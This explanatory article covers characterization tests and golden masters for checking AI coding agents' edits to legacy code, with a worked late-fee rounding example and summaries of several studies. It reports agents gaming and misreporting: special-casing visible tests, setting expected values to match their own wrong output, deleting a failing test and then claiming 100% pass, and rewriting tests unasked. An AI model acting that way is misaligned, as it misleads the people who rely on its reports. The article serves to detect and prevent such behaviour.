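Two easy checks make this run more trustworthy. The team can confirm that the number of tests that ran matches the number recorded, since a skipped test doesn't count as a failure. They can also plant an obvious fault, such as a doubled late fee, in a copy of the agent's version and confirm that the tests fail. If the tests still pass, something is wrong with them or with how their results are judged.

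Testing is also safer if the program under test can't influence the comparison. For their stricter check, Hu and colleagues ran each solution in a separate process, collected its answers and compared them without using the ordinary testing tool. Recordings of whole systems can work this way with little extra effort.

A team that has recorded the fees on 3,000 balances could give the agent 2,000 of them and hold back 1,000 for the test run that decides whether to accept the agent's work. If the agent changed the rounding and wrote special cases for the balances it could see, even ten held-back balances would almost always reveal the change. The SpecBench results suggest that some held-back tests should also combine features, such as a discount, a late fee and a change of address in the same billing period.

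Hiding tests should hinder an agent less in legacy work than in ImpossibleBench, where the agent could lose information about what the program was supposed to do. In legacy work, the agent can still read the old code and run it on any input, so only the test cases that will decide the result need to be hidden.

A team that tells the agent which held-back cases failed should move those cases to the visible set and record new held-back cases from the old program.

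**A way to stop and ask.** The agent needs instructions for a recorded test that conflicts with its task. They could read:

> The tests in this folder record what the system does now. Do not change them or write code that treats their inputs as special cases. If the task requires changing recorded behavior, stop and report the test, its expected result and the conflicting part of the request. A correct report counts as completing the task.

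The last sentence is based on Vaid's finding about acceptance. An agent told only to make every test pass has no acceptable result to offer when a test conflicts with the request. For the same reason, the program that runs the agent should end the task when it receives such a report, rather than send another message that the tests failed.

Models respond so differently to instructions that each team should test the wording of its instructions on its own agent. In a simple trial, the team takes a few old, completed tasks and changes one expected result in each, so that the agent can't pass honestly. The team then counts how often the agent reports the conflict and how often it finds another way to pass. The team should also run the unaltered tasks to check that the agent doesn't stop to ask about every test, which would make it much less useful.

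## When a characterization test fails

When a characterization test fails, there are four possible causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | The edit broke behavior that should have stayed the same | Repair the code and keep the test |
| Requested change | The edit changed what the team wanted to change | Update the expected result |
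| Old fault now fixed | The test recorded a fault, and the edit removed it | Find out who relies on the fault, then update the test or restore the old behavior |
| Incidental detail | The test recorded something nobody needs, such as a line number in an error message | Loosen the test |

A team that mistakes a regression for a requested change will record the damage as expected behavior. An agent that makes the opposite mistake may undo the requested work. Engineers at Meta frequently complained of this second mistake, according to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025). The company's repair agent would reverse the change that had made a test fail, or edit the program, when it should have updated the test. Meta then added a check of how closely each proposed repair reversed the original change.

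### Finding the cause

The first step is to rerun the failing test several times on both the old code and the agent's version. If it also fails on the old code, the agent's edit is not the cause, and the team should look for something else that changed, such as an expired certificate. If the result varies between runs of the same version, the test is flaky.

Next, the team compares the old and new output for the same input and describes the difference in a sentence, such as "The late fee on $133.70 rose from $2.00 to $2.01." A shorter test makes this easier. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes a tool that deletes lines from the end of a test as long as the two versions still give different outputs. Grouping failures that show the same difference also helps, since one edit can cause many failures.

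The third step is to check whether the requested change should have caused the difference. In one change to the SciPy library, developers set out to make a function more precise, and its result changed in the last few decimal places, as intended. In another, they wanted a function to accept more kinds of arrays, but its result for the same data rose from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in that request required a different result, and the difference turned out to be a regression.

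Language models can help with this matching, but they make many mistakes. Pradel labeled 164 differences by hand and found that 139 were intended. When asked only whether each difference was intended, GPT-4o-mini flagged 91% of the unintended ones, but just 24% of its flags were correct. Adding four questions, such as whether the difference was noteworthy and whether the test used valid inputs, raised the share of correct flags to 58% but lowered the share of unintended differences it found to 60%. Newer models are probably better at this. Even so, it is safer to use a model to decide which failures a person should read first than to dismiss failures.

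Becker and colleagues treat any specific change in behavior as suspicious if the developer's request was meant only to refactor, remove unused code or add something new. They treat a failure as a likely false alarm if the test required a certain number of calls to a function or a fixed order of key-value pairs.

Finally, the team has to ask who depends on the old behavior. It can search for callers, reports and scheduled jobs, but the search will miss some users outside the code. Becker and colleagues found that engineers answered fastest when the question described the behavior and left out the test code, for example by asking if a value that used to be true should now be false. Engineers could then dismiss an intended change in no more than a few minutes. A question about the order of items in a large data structure takes far longer to answer, so the team should first find out which items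 are used.

### Twelve failures from one request

Suppose a team gives an agent this request: "Round late fees to the nearest cent instead of dropping the fraction. Change nothing else." The agent switches `late_fee` to Python's `round`, moves the rounding into a shared function and tidies some nearby code. Twelve tests that passed every time on the old version now fail every time on the new one.

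| No. | Recorded behavior | Agent's version | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The fee on $133.70 is $2.00 | $2.01 | Requested change |
| 2 | The fee on $5.00 is $0.07 | $0.08 | Requested change |
| 3 | A bill with $133.70 overdue comes to $135.70 | $135.71 | Requested change |
| 4 | Late fees for March total $412.00 | $412.63 | Requested change |
| 5 | A 5% discount on $19.99 is $0.99 | $1.00 | Regression |
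| 6 | A 7% tax on $10.10 is $0.70 | $0.71 | Regression |
| 7 | A customer who owes $4.99 gets a reminder | No reminder | Regression |
| 8 | The yearly statement shows a $1.99 fee on $133.70 | $2.01 | Old fault now fixed |
| 9 | An unknown account number stops the payment import | The import skips the payment | Old fault now fixed |
| 10 | The program calls `late_fee` twice per bill | Once | Incidental detail |
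| 11 | An error message mentions line 41 | Line 57 | Incidental detail |
| 12 | The web service sends the balance before the fee | The fee comes first | Incidental detail |

The first three follow directly from the request, but the fourth needs a calculation. If 63 of the March fees rose by a cent each, they explain the whole 63-cent rise in the total. A 65-cent rise would mean that something else had changed as well.

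Failures 5 and 6 both occurred because the agent also applied the new rounding function to discounts and taxes. The request covered only late fees, so this change was out of scope even if consistent rounding looks like an improvement. Tax rounding may also have its own legal rules. In failure 7, the agent made the program stop early when the fee is zero, which also skipped the reminder.

The agent should repair these three before anyone accepts its work. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests from earlier tasks before finishing, while a repair is still local. The repair must address the cause. In one of their cases, an agent fixed only the code that the tests reached, and its change passed two tasks in a row but still broke code that came later.

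Failure 8 has two causes. The old statement calculated the fee on whole dollars, so it showed $1.99 when the bill showed $2.00. The agent fixed this by making the statement use `late_fee`, and the requested rounding added another cent. Accounting should know about this because customers already have statements with the old figure.

The team should restore the old behavior for failure 9 and plan a proper fix separately. This change also looks like an improvement, because one bad account number no longer blocks the other payments. But if an employee uses the stopped imports to find mistyped account numbers, the new version would lose those payments without warning.

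Pradel found 11 pull requests that accidentally fixed a bug and 19 that introduced regressions. One of the 11 was meant to speed up the grouping of data in pandas, and it also stopped a crash on missing values. Developers who learn of such a fix can mention it in the release notes.

The team should loosen the tests behind the last three failures if nobody uses the details those tests check. Failure 12 is harmless if other programs find the fee by its name, but a program that reads the first number as the balance would now get the fee. After loosening a test, the team should confirm that it still passes on the old code and still fails when someone deliberately adds a relevant fault.

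### Why the expected results can't stay frozen

Making the recorded tests read-only protects them while the agent works. Most tasks are meant to change some behavior, though, so the team will have to update some expected results.

An agent shouldn't make these changes alone, though. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?* (2026), the software testing consultant Gil Zilberfeld describes an agent that declared its own tests wrong and rewrote them seven times in one build. It was at least partly right, because one test never recreated the timing fault it was meant to. But Zilberfeld doesn't normally read the logs and had to ask Claude to search them for such cases. He points out that running a test gives a repeatable result, whereas the agent's judgment about whether the test or the code is wrong may change the next day.

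Zilberfeld's agent had written both the code and the tests, so either could be mistaken. However, a characterization test that passed repeatedly on the old program accurately records what that program did. If an agent calls such a test wrong, it should have to identify the part of the request that changes the behavior, the old bug that the test preserves, or the incidental detail that the test checks.

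### Who approves a new expected result

In the simplest arrangement, the agent proposes each new expected result and a person approves it. The agent reports the old result, the new result and the part of the request that explains the difference. This needs no preparation and works for surprises such as the payment import. The main weakness is that the reviewer reads the agent's explanation before forming an opinion, and may accept the explanation because it is plausible even when it is wrong.

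*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) gives a good reason to include deletions in this rule. An agent that repeatedly failed to repair a website navigation test removed it, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. The paper concludes that people should approve changes to assertions and to the set of tests that run.

A team can also put test edits in a separate pull request. The reviewer then doesn't have to find the change from 200 to 201 among hundreds of lines of code, and the project's history records the reason for it. Somebody still has to judge whether the edits are right. The edited tests should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The team has to merge the two pull requests together, since either one alone would leave some tests failing.

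A third option is to list the expected differences before the agent starts. Suppose accounting wants half a cent to round up. The team can write the new fee as a rule:

```python
def listed_fee(balance_cents):
    if balance_cents < 500:
        return 0
    return (balance_cents * 15 + 500) // 1000
```

Adding 500 before the division makes the result round to the nearest cent, with halves going up. The team can then compare this rule with both the recordings and the agent's version. All fees here are in cents:

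| Balance | Recorded fee | Listed fee | Agent's fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5.00 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| $7.00 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| $133.37 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| $133.70 | 200 | 201 | 201 |

The agent's only mistake is at $7.00. The exact fee is 10.5 cents, which Python's `round` turns into 10 because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. The characterization test at $7.00 passes because the old fee was also 10 cents. The tests at $5.00 and $133.70 fail even though the agent's fees are correct. A team that reviewed only the failing tests would miss the mistake at $7.00.

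This option also has the advantage that people decide what is correct before they see the agent's output. It takes more work, though, and nobody will foresee every effect on totals and reports. A sensible compromise is to list the direct effects in advance, have the agent report any other differences, and put the approved test edits in a separate pull request.

### Regenerating a golden master

Approving changes one at a time is impractical when a single request changes 1,500 stored results, so a team may be tempted to regenerate the whole recording with one command.

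Suppose a golden master contains 3,000 bills. The new rounding changes 1,500 of them, and 12 of those also have a wrong discount. The reviewer sees a long list of pairs like this one, in which the last seven digits are the fee:

```
-0004711SMITH     0000200
+0004711SMITH     0000201
```

If the reviewer checks 50 of the changed bills at random, there is about a 66% chance that the sample will include none of the 12 faulty ones. In that case, the reviewer approves the new recording, and the golden master becomes a fault-enforcing test, which will fail if someone corrects the discounts.

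A developer who later corrects the discounts will see the test fail and face a harder problem than the original reviewer did. As Charoosaei and colleagues point out, the developer has to decide whether a regression or a wrong test caused the failure, which can mean going through recent changes to both the code and the tests.

Large recordings make careless approval likely. The false alarms that practitioners reported to Fujita and colleagues came during intentional updates, when someone has to approve a new recording.

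Building the new golden master without the agent's output is safer. A short program takes the old recording, applies the listed rule to each late fee, recalculates the totals and saves the result. The team then compares the agent's output with this file. The 1,488 correct bills match, so a person only has to examine the 12 with wrong discounts. If the team can't write such a rule, it can at least group the differences by type and approve one group at a time.

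### How people and agents edit tests in practice

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests that bore traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that did not. Developers merged all of them between January 2025 and April 2026, in 391 Java repositories. Among pull requests of similar size in the same repository, those with agent traces changed test code more often. When all projects were pooled, the two groups changed test code about equally often, because agents were most active in projects that changed tests less often.

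The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Among human-authored pull requests that changed both program code and tests, 52.8% modified a test with no detected link to the changed code, so the odds were 0.528/0.472, or about 1.12. Among agent-supported pull requests, the figure was 44.9%, so the odds were about 0.81. The odds ratio is 0.81/1.12, or roughly 0.73, where 1 would mean no difference. Agent-supported pull requests modified such tests about 85% as often as human-authored ones (44.9/52.8), not 73% as often, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages.

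Agent-supported pull requests were more likely to add tests (odds ratios 1.50 to 1.58, depending on the setting) and less likely to modify (0.70 to 0.76) or delete them (0.51 to 0.77). The table gives the estimates for tests that call the changed program code in a typical repository.

| Action | Human-authored | Agent-supported | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a test | 34.5% | 43.3% | 1.56 |
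| Modify a test | 26.4% | 21.7% | 0.76 |
| Delete a test | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.77 |

The figures aren't enough to conclude that agents rarely tamper with tests, because the study includes only merged pull requests. If a reviewer rejected a pull request because the agent had deleted a test, it isn't in the data. If the reviewer made the agent restore the test before merging, the merged version shows no deletion. The data also don't include motives, so changing an expected fee from 200 to 201 counts as a modification whether the team asked for rounding or the agent was hiding a mistake. A low rate of modification could also mean that agents left outdated tests alone, or that developers gave them tasks that mostly needed new tests.

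In the study by Milanese and colleagues, 0.79% of the tests modified in agent-supported pull requests lost all of their own checks, compared with 0.49% in human-authored ones. This is the study's closest measure of tampering, but a few projects account for most of the cases, and some of the checks may have moved to shared code. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. They still recommend checking that a modified test contains an assertion, which takes very little time.

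The repositories are also far from typical legacy systems. The median one was 1.3 years old and had three authors.

Tests in an agent's pull request can change before the merge. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 agent pull requests in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. The share that added or modified test files rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. The rate at which later commits revised test files from the agent's first submission was 4% for Codex, 34% for Claude Code and 59% for Devin. Haque and colleagues couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an agent made these revisions, and they didn't count deleted test files. Still, the higher rates suggest that a reviewer who approves an expected result early should check it again just before the merge.

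### Tests that pass but are out of date

A test can also need an update without failing, as the $7.00 example shows. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents find such tests. For each of 314 changes from ten Java projects, agents received the new program code with the old tests and had to update the tests. The researchers then compared the agents' edits with those the developers had made.

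The score, called F1, combines two shares: how many of the tests that developers changed the agent also changed, and how many of the agent's changes matched the developers'. A perfect score is 100%. The seven combinations of agent and model had these averages:

| Type of test | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Fails after the change | 59.9% |
| Missing, because the behavior is new | 52.9% |
| Passes, but no longer properly checks the updated behavior | 35.8% |

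One change affected how jsoup, a library for reading web pages, indents its output. Three tests failed, and the three agents that Shang and colleagues examine in detail repaired all of them. A fourth test removed the line breaks before comparing the output, so it passed even though the layout had changed. The developers rewrote it to check the layout, but none of the three agents did. The paper describes the agents' method as a loop of running tests, finding failures and fixing them, which gives no sign that a passing test needs updating.

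The agents also edited tests that the developers had left unchanged. When the developers had changed only one test, the agents changed about 3.6 on average. This is another reason to require approval for each edit, although the developers' choice of which tests to change isn't always the only reasonable one.

The agents were also instructed to make the tests match the new code, which was assumed to be correct. The scores therefore measure how well agents update tests after a good change, not how well they recognize a regression. An agent with the same instructions would have changed the discount test in the billing example to expect $1.00.

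To find outdated tests that still pass, a team can record which tests run the changed code and review those as well as the failures, though many of them will not need a change. Shang and colleagues tried a simple search for tests that call changed code directly. It found 59% of the outdated tests that still passed, compared with an average of 42% for the agents, but only about 2% of the tests it flagged needed a change. A reviewer can start with tests that clean or simplify the output before comparing it, since these are the most likely to hide a difference.

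## Deciding when to require the tests

Recording tests, checking them and judging their failures all take time, so a team needs to know whether the tests reduce the damage that agents do. A direct trial would have the same agents make the same changes to untested old code, with characterization tests recorded first in half of the runs, and count regressions with a separate set of hidden tests. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Oueslati and colleagues came closest, but every run of their system included tests generated from the old program. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, which covers 87 research records up to September 2026, still lists a similar experiment as future work.

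The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from agents that already had tests, wrote their own or worked on new code.

### Telling an agent which tests to run

The 6.08% regression rate reported in *TDAD* comes from an experiment on 100 real issues in popular, well-tested Python projects. Alonso and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, attempt each issue in three settings. The first used an ordinary prompt. The second added instructions to write tests before code. The third also supplied a file listing which existing tests each source file could affect, with instructions to run those tests and fix any failures. A program built the list by tracing calls and imports.

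| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions plus list of tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Old tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one old test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With the list, the agent broke far fewer tests, but about a third of its patches still broke something. Most of the difference in broken tests comes from a few very bad patches. On one issue, the agent broke all 322 old tests with the ordinary prompt and only 12 with the list. On another, it broke all 80 with the ordinary prompt and submitted no patch with the list.

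Alonso and colleagues give separate figures for five such issues. Without those five, the agent broke 156, 112 and 143 tests in the three settings, or 1.6% to 1.8% in each. Leaving them out makes for a harsh comparison, because a list of relevant tests should help most with this kind of severe damage. But five issues are too few to show that it does, and the paper includes no significance tests.

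Alonso and colleagues think the test-first instructions did harm because they took up room in a small model's prompt and encouraged larger edits. A handful of issues account for the increase, so it is safer to conclude that the instructions didn't help. An agent told to test carefully still has to know which old behavior is at risk. In an untested legacy system, the list of affected tests would be almost empty, and characterization tests could fill it. This is a reasonable argument for writing them, but the experiment didn't test it.

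Taking the choice of tests away from the agent may also help. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a system for speeding up existing code, in which a separate controller runs the affected tests after each round of edits and reports any failures to the agent. The controller ran 47% to 99% fewer tests than running the full suite would have required, and the final patches were correct more often than when the agent decided what to test.

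In *FrontierRefactor* (2026), agents that chose to run a project's tests succeeded in 31.7% of runs, compared with 30.2% for those that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents may also have run the tests more often on harder tasks, and the benchmark is about improving performance as well as preserving behavior.

### Telling an agent how to test

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. Across four models, the number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. For three of the models, the prompts substantially changed the number of model calls or tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for). The agents' test files contained more statements that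 printed values than assertions that checked them, so much of this testing was a way of exploring the code.

In September 2026, *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, by the programmer Dan Luu, tested a much wider range of instructions. Agents had to implement Zstd, a data-compression format, from its public specification. Luu ran GPT-5.6 Sol 80 times at each of two effort levels for each of 26 prompt conditions, most of which named a testing technique or tool. The main measure was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

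No condition did dramatically better than the rest, and the prompt with no testing instructions did well above average. Test-driven development did poorly, as Luu had predicted with 55% confidence. Differential testing, which compares the outputs of two versions, had the third-worst result. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the exact ranking of the conditions.

The way the agents worked explains much of this. They made some sort of comparison in 135 of the 160 differential-testing runs, but they never built two complete implementations, and they often put the same mistake into both things they compared. Agents told to use mutation testing rarely did so properly. Those told to use test-driven development wrote about twice as many tests but often chose easy inputs. For example, Zstd can divide data into four streams, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, so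 the test couldn't detect whether the program had put them in the wrong order.

The result for differential testing doesn't carry over well to legacy code, because Luu's agents had to write their own second version, while a legacy team already has the old program, which can't contain a mistake the agent has just made. The weak inputs are more relevant, since a characterization test with four identical streams would miss the same fault, however accurately it recorded the old output. Agents are also likely to use characterization tests only superficially, as Luu's agents did with other techniques, which is another reason to have an ordinary program do the recording and comparing. In Luu's experience, agents add tests fairly well once a person has helped set up a good structure.

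Test-driven development can also be expensive. *TDD inside the agent loop* reports a small trial on new code in which working test-first used about 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, with no clear gain in quality. The cost probably rose by less, because many of those tokens came from rereading earlier text, which is cheap. The article's author doesn't ask agents to write tests first but still wants good regression tests, and uses mutation testing to check them.

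The survey also describes an experiment with two sets of reusable instructions for test-driven development. With one, the agent solved four of 14 tasks instead of three and used 78% more tokens. With the other, it solved seven of ten instead of eight and used 37% fewer. A difference of one task either way is too small to justify a rule. Test-driven development also uses tokens on every task, whereas a team does most of the work on a characterization suite once and can then reuse it.

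### Faster work without better understanding

A team might hope that the agent's supervisor understands the old system well enough to notice what a change could break. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people understand unfamiliar code after changing it with an AI assistant. Fifteen graduate students added one feature to a 3,818-line web application without GitHub Copilot, then a similar feature with it. They had 30 minutes for each feature and answered questions about the code afterward.

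With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the task in about half the time. Their understanding didn't improve. They averaged 7.9 out of 15 on the comprehension questions without Copilot and 7.3 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer but did badly on the questions.

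Everyone used Copilot second, so practice with the application probably explains some of the gain in speed. Practice should also have raised comprehension scores, so their lack of improvement is more striking. But with only 15 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction, and experienced maintainers may behave differently.

The students who understood more tended to go back and read the code after adding to it. They did so 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), which this study extends, found that weaker performers spent more of their code-writing time pasting from Copilot's chat. Neither study shows that rereading causes understanding, since stronger students may simply reread more.

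In a legacy system, a working change is poor evidence that its author knows what else the change affects. Tests can preserve some of that knowledge, but someone still has to understand a test failure well enough to decide what to do about it.

### An engine replacement at Apache SkyWalking

Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (March 2026) describes a project that used this kind of comparison. SkyWalking is a nine-year-old system for monitoring software, with hundreds of production deployments. A maintainer wanted to replace the engine that runs users' scripts, but the results had to stay the same because users had built dashboards and alerts on them. Coding agents, mainly Claude Code, changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks. The maintainer estimates that a senior engineer would have needed five to eight months.

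The maintainer had the tests run more than 1,290 script expressions through both the old and new engines and fail if any results differed. Every pull request also had to pass tests that started the whole server with real storage.

Claude still needed supervision even with the tests. It sometimes satisfied a test with a hack, or kept going when its work conflicted with the plan, and the maintainer regularly had to stop it and start again. During review, OpenAI's Codex found that Claude had set the expected values in some tests to match its own wrong results. Taking those values from the old engine would have prevented that error.

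The account shows that a large replacement can work this way, but there was no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the tests' contribution from that of an expert who planned and supervised the work. The account also gives no count of regressions after release.

### The case against a blanket rule

The most obvious objection is that the tests take too much time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) replies that this excuse no longer holds because an agent can now produce tests in minutes. That is a good answer for writing the tests, but people still have to find out which behavior matters and review the doubtful results.

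A rough calculation shows when the tests are worth requiring. Suppose it costs $500 to record and review tests for one part of a system, and each agent change has a 2.5% chance of causing a silent regression, about the rate at which the agents studied by Cuadron and Gupta broke a protected test. If the new tests would catch half of these regressions, they pay for themselves on a single change only if a regression costs more than $40,000 (500 / 0.0125). Over 20 changes, the threshold falls to $2,000. Upkeep raises these thresholds, and a higher risk of regression in tangled code lowers them.

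Developers also have to update the tests as the system changes. Milanese and colleagues point out that agents' tests become part of long-lived suites, which developers then have to understand and maintain. Once a migration is finished, a team can reduce this work by deleting thousands of stored outputs and keeping a few dozen tests of behavior that people care about.

Characterization tests also preserve old faults. Thompson accepts this because the tests make later changes visible, and recording the behavior before the agent's edit at least keeps the agent's new faults out of the tests. But for a prototype with no users, tests of the intended behavior would be more useful.

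The most serious objection to requiring characterization tests is that they can give false assurance. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent's change had passed a test the agent chose to run. Hidden tests of the requested fix still failed for 28% of the changes when the agent had run the file or module containing those tests, and for 40% when it had run other tests from the project. Characterization tests can't check the requested fix either, because they record the behavior of the old program, which doesn't contain the fix.

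Tests can also be misleading when an agent works against them repeatedly. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment with generated tests for 449 tasks. Among the first patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed a separate evaluation. These models are old, but the result is still a reason to hold back some tests from the agent.

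This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof, but a much weaker reason to go without the tests. In 19 of the failures Yan and Kjolstad recorded for Codex 5.5, only an older test revealed the problem. A reviewer who also sees which planted faults the tests missed is less likely to trust the tests too much.

Tests are also of little use for code that will soon be removed. If a company will shut down a program next month, the tests have almost no time to catch mistakes. But deleting part of a system is risky, so the team should record what the remaining parts do before an agent removes anything.

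In an emergency, such as a security hole that attackers are already using, the team may have to release the fix before writing the tests. It can still record the old behavior afterward by running the earlier version from version control, then check what else the fix changed.

### What else could protect the system

Smaller changes are easier to review and undo, and they usually put less behavior at risk. One way to make an agent's patch smaller is to automatically undo one piece at a time, leaving each piece out if the tests still pass. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* tried this with tests the agents had written themselves, but 3,777 of the 6,724 patches had no separate test command that the method could use. In poorly tested code, trimming may also remove a necessary edit that no test checked.

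In a staged release, the team gives the new version to perhaps 1% of customers, watches for trouble and returns to the old version if necessary. This works well for crashes and slow pages but badly for silent regressions, because nobody goes back to the old version unless they notice a problem. A late fee that is one cent too high won't trigger an alarm unless someone compares the totals. Restoring the old code also doesn't take back payments or letters that have already been sent. Parallel running avoids both problems, so it is safer for a system that moves money.

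Human review finds problems that tests of behavior miss. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks and found that their code often worked but wasn't ready to use because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. In a later METR review that Alonso and colleagues describe, maintainers would have rejected about half of 296 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. But reviewers see mainly the lines that changed, and they may not know that a report elsewhere in the system depends on those lines. Review works better when reviewers also have a list of the differences in behavior.

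A formal proof of equivalence could cover every possible input, which no sample of tests can do. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the program, and that description may be wrong, as Blain found with COBOL truncation. Agents also need help choosing what to prove. In Luu's experiment, agents given proof tools mostly proved simple properties that had little to do with the likely bugs.

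For some small functions, a team can get the same certainty by testing every input. `late_fee` takes one whole number, so a script can check in a few seconds whether the old and new versions agree on all ten million balances below $100,000. This isn't feasible when the result also depends on a customer's history, the date and a database.

None of these methods replaces a record of the old behavior entirely, but for a minor change they may be enough.

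### Matching the tests to the stakes

How much testing an edit needs depends less on its size than on whether the team can undo the consequences, whether anyone would notice a mistake, and how often agents will change the same code. The agent's change to `late_fee`, for example, is only a few lines long, but it affects what customers pay.

Some of the evidence is easy to collect automatically. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring tasks, rejects a change if it breaks a relevant test and checks that the agent didn't edit the test files. A company could run both checks on every pull request and have people examine the rest of the evidence.

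The table lists suggested requirements for different levels. These are judgments based on indirect evidence, and a team should adjust them after seeing which regressions reach its users.

| Change | What to require | Evidence the reviewer should see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small edit that is easy to undo, such as a label on an internal page | Any existing tests | The changed lines, the test results and a quick way to restore the old version |
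| Deleting code that seems unused | Characterization tests for the parts that will remain | Searches and usage logs that show no remaining users, and passing tests for the other parts |
| A routine change to an internal tool or report | Tests of the affected function and its callers, including boundary values, recorded before the edit | Results on the old and new code, proof that the agent left the recorded tests alone, and a reason for each new expected result |
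| A customer-facing change that the company can correct later, such as a new discount | All of the above, plus a golden master of realistic cases, planted faults near the change and some held-back cases | The planted faults that the tests missed, the held-back results, a list of expected differences and a plan for a staged release |
| A change to a payments engine, payroll or benefits system | All of the above, plus whole-system recordings that include year-end, parallel running, load tests and approval from the people responsible for the rules | An explanation of every difference between the versions, separate results for rounding and boundary faults, load-test results, and a rehearsed plan for restoring the old version and correcting payments already sent |
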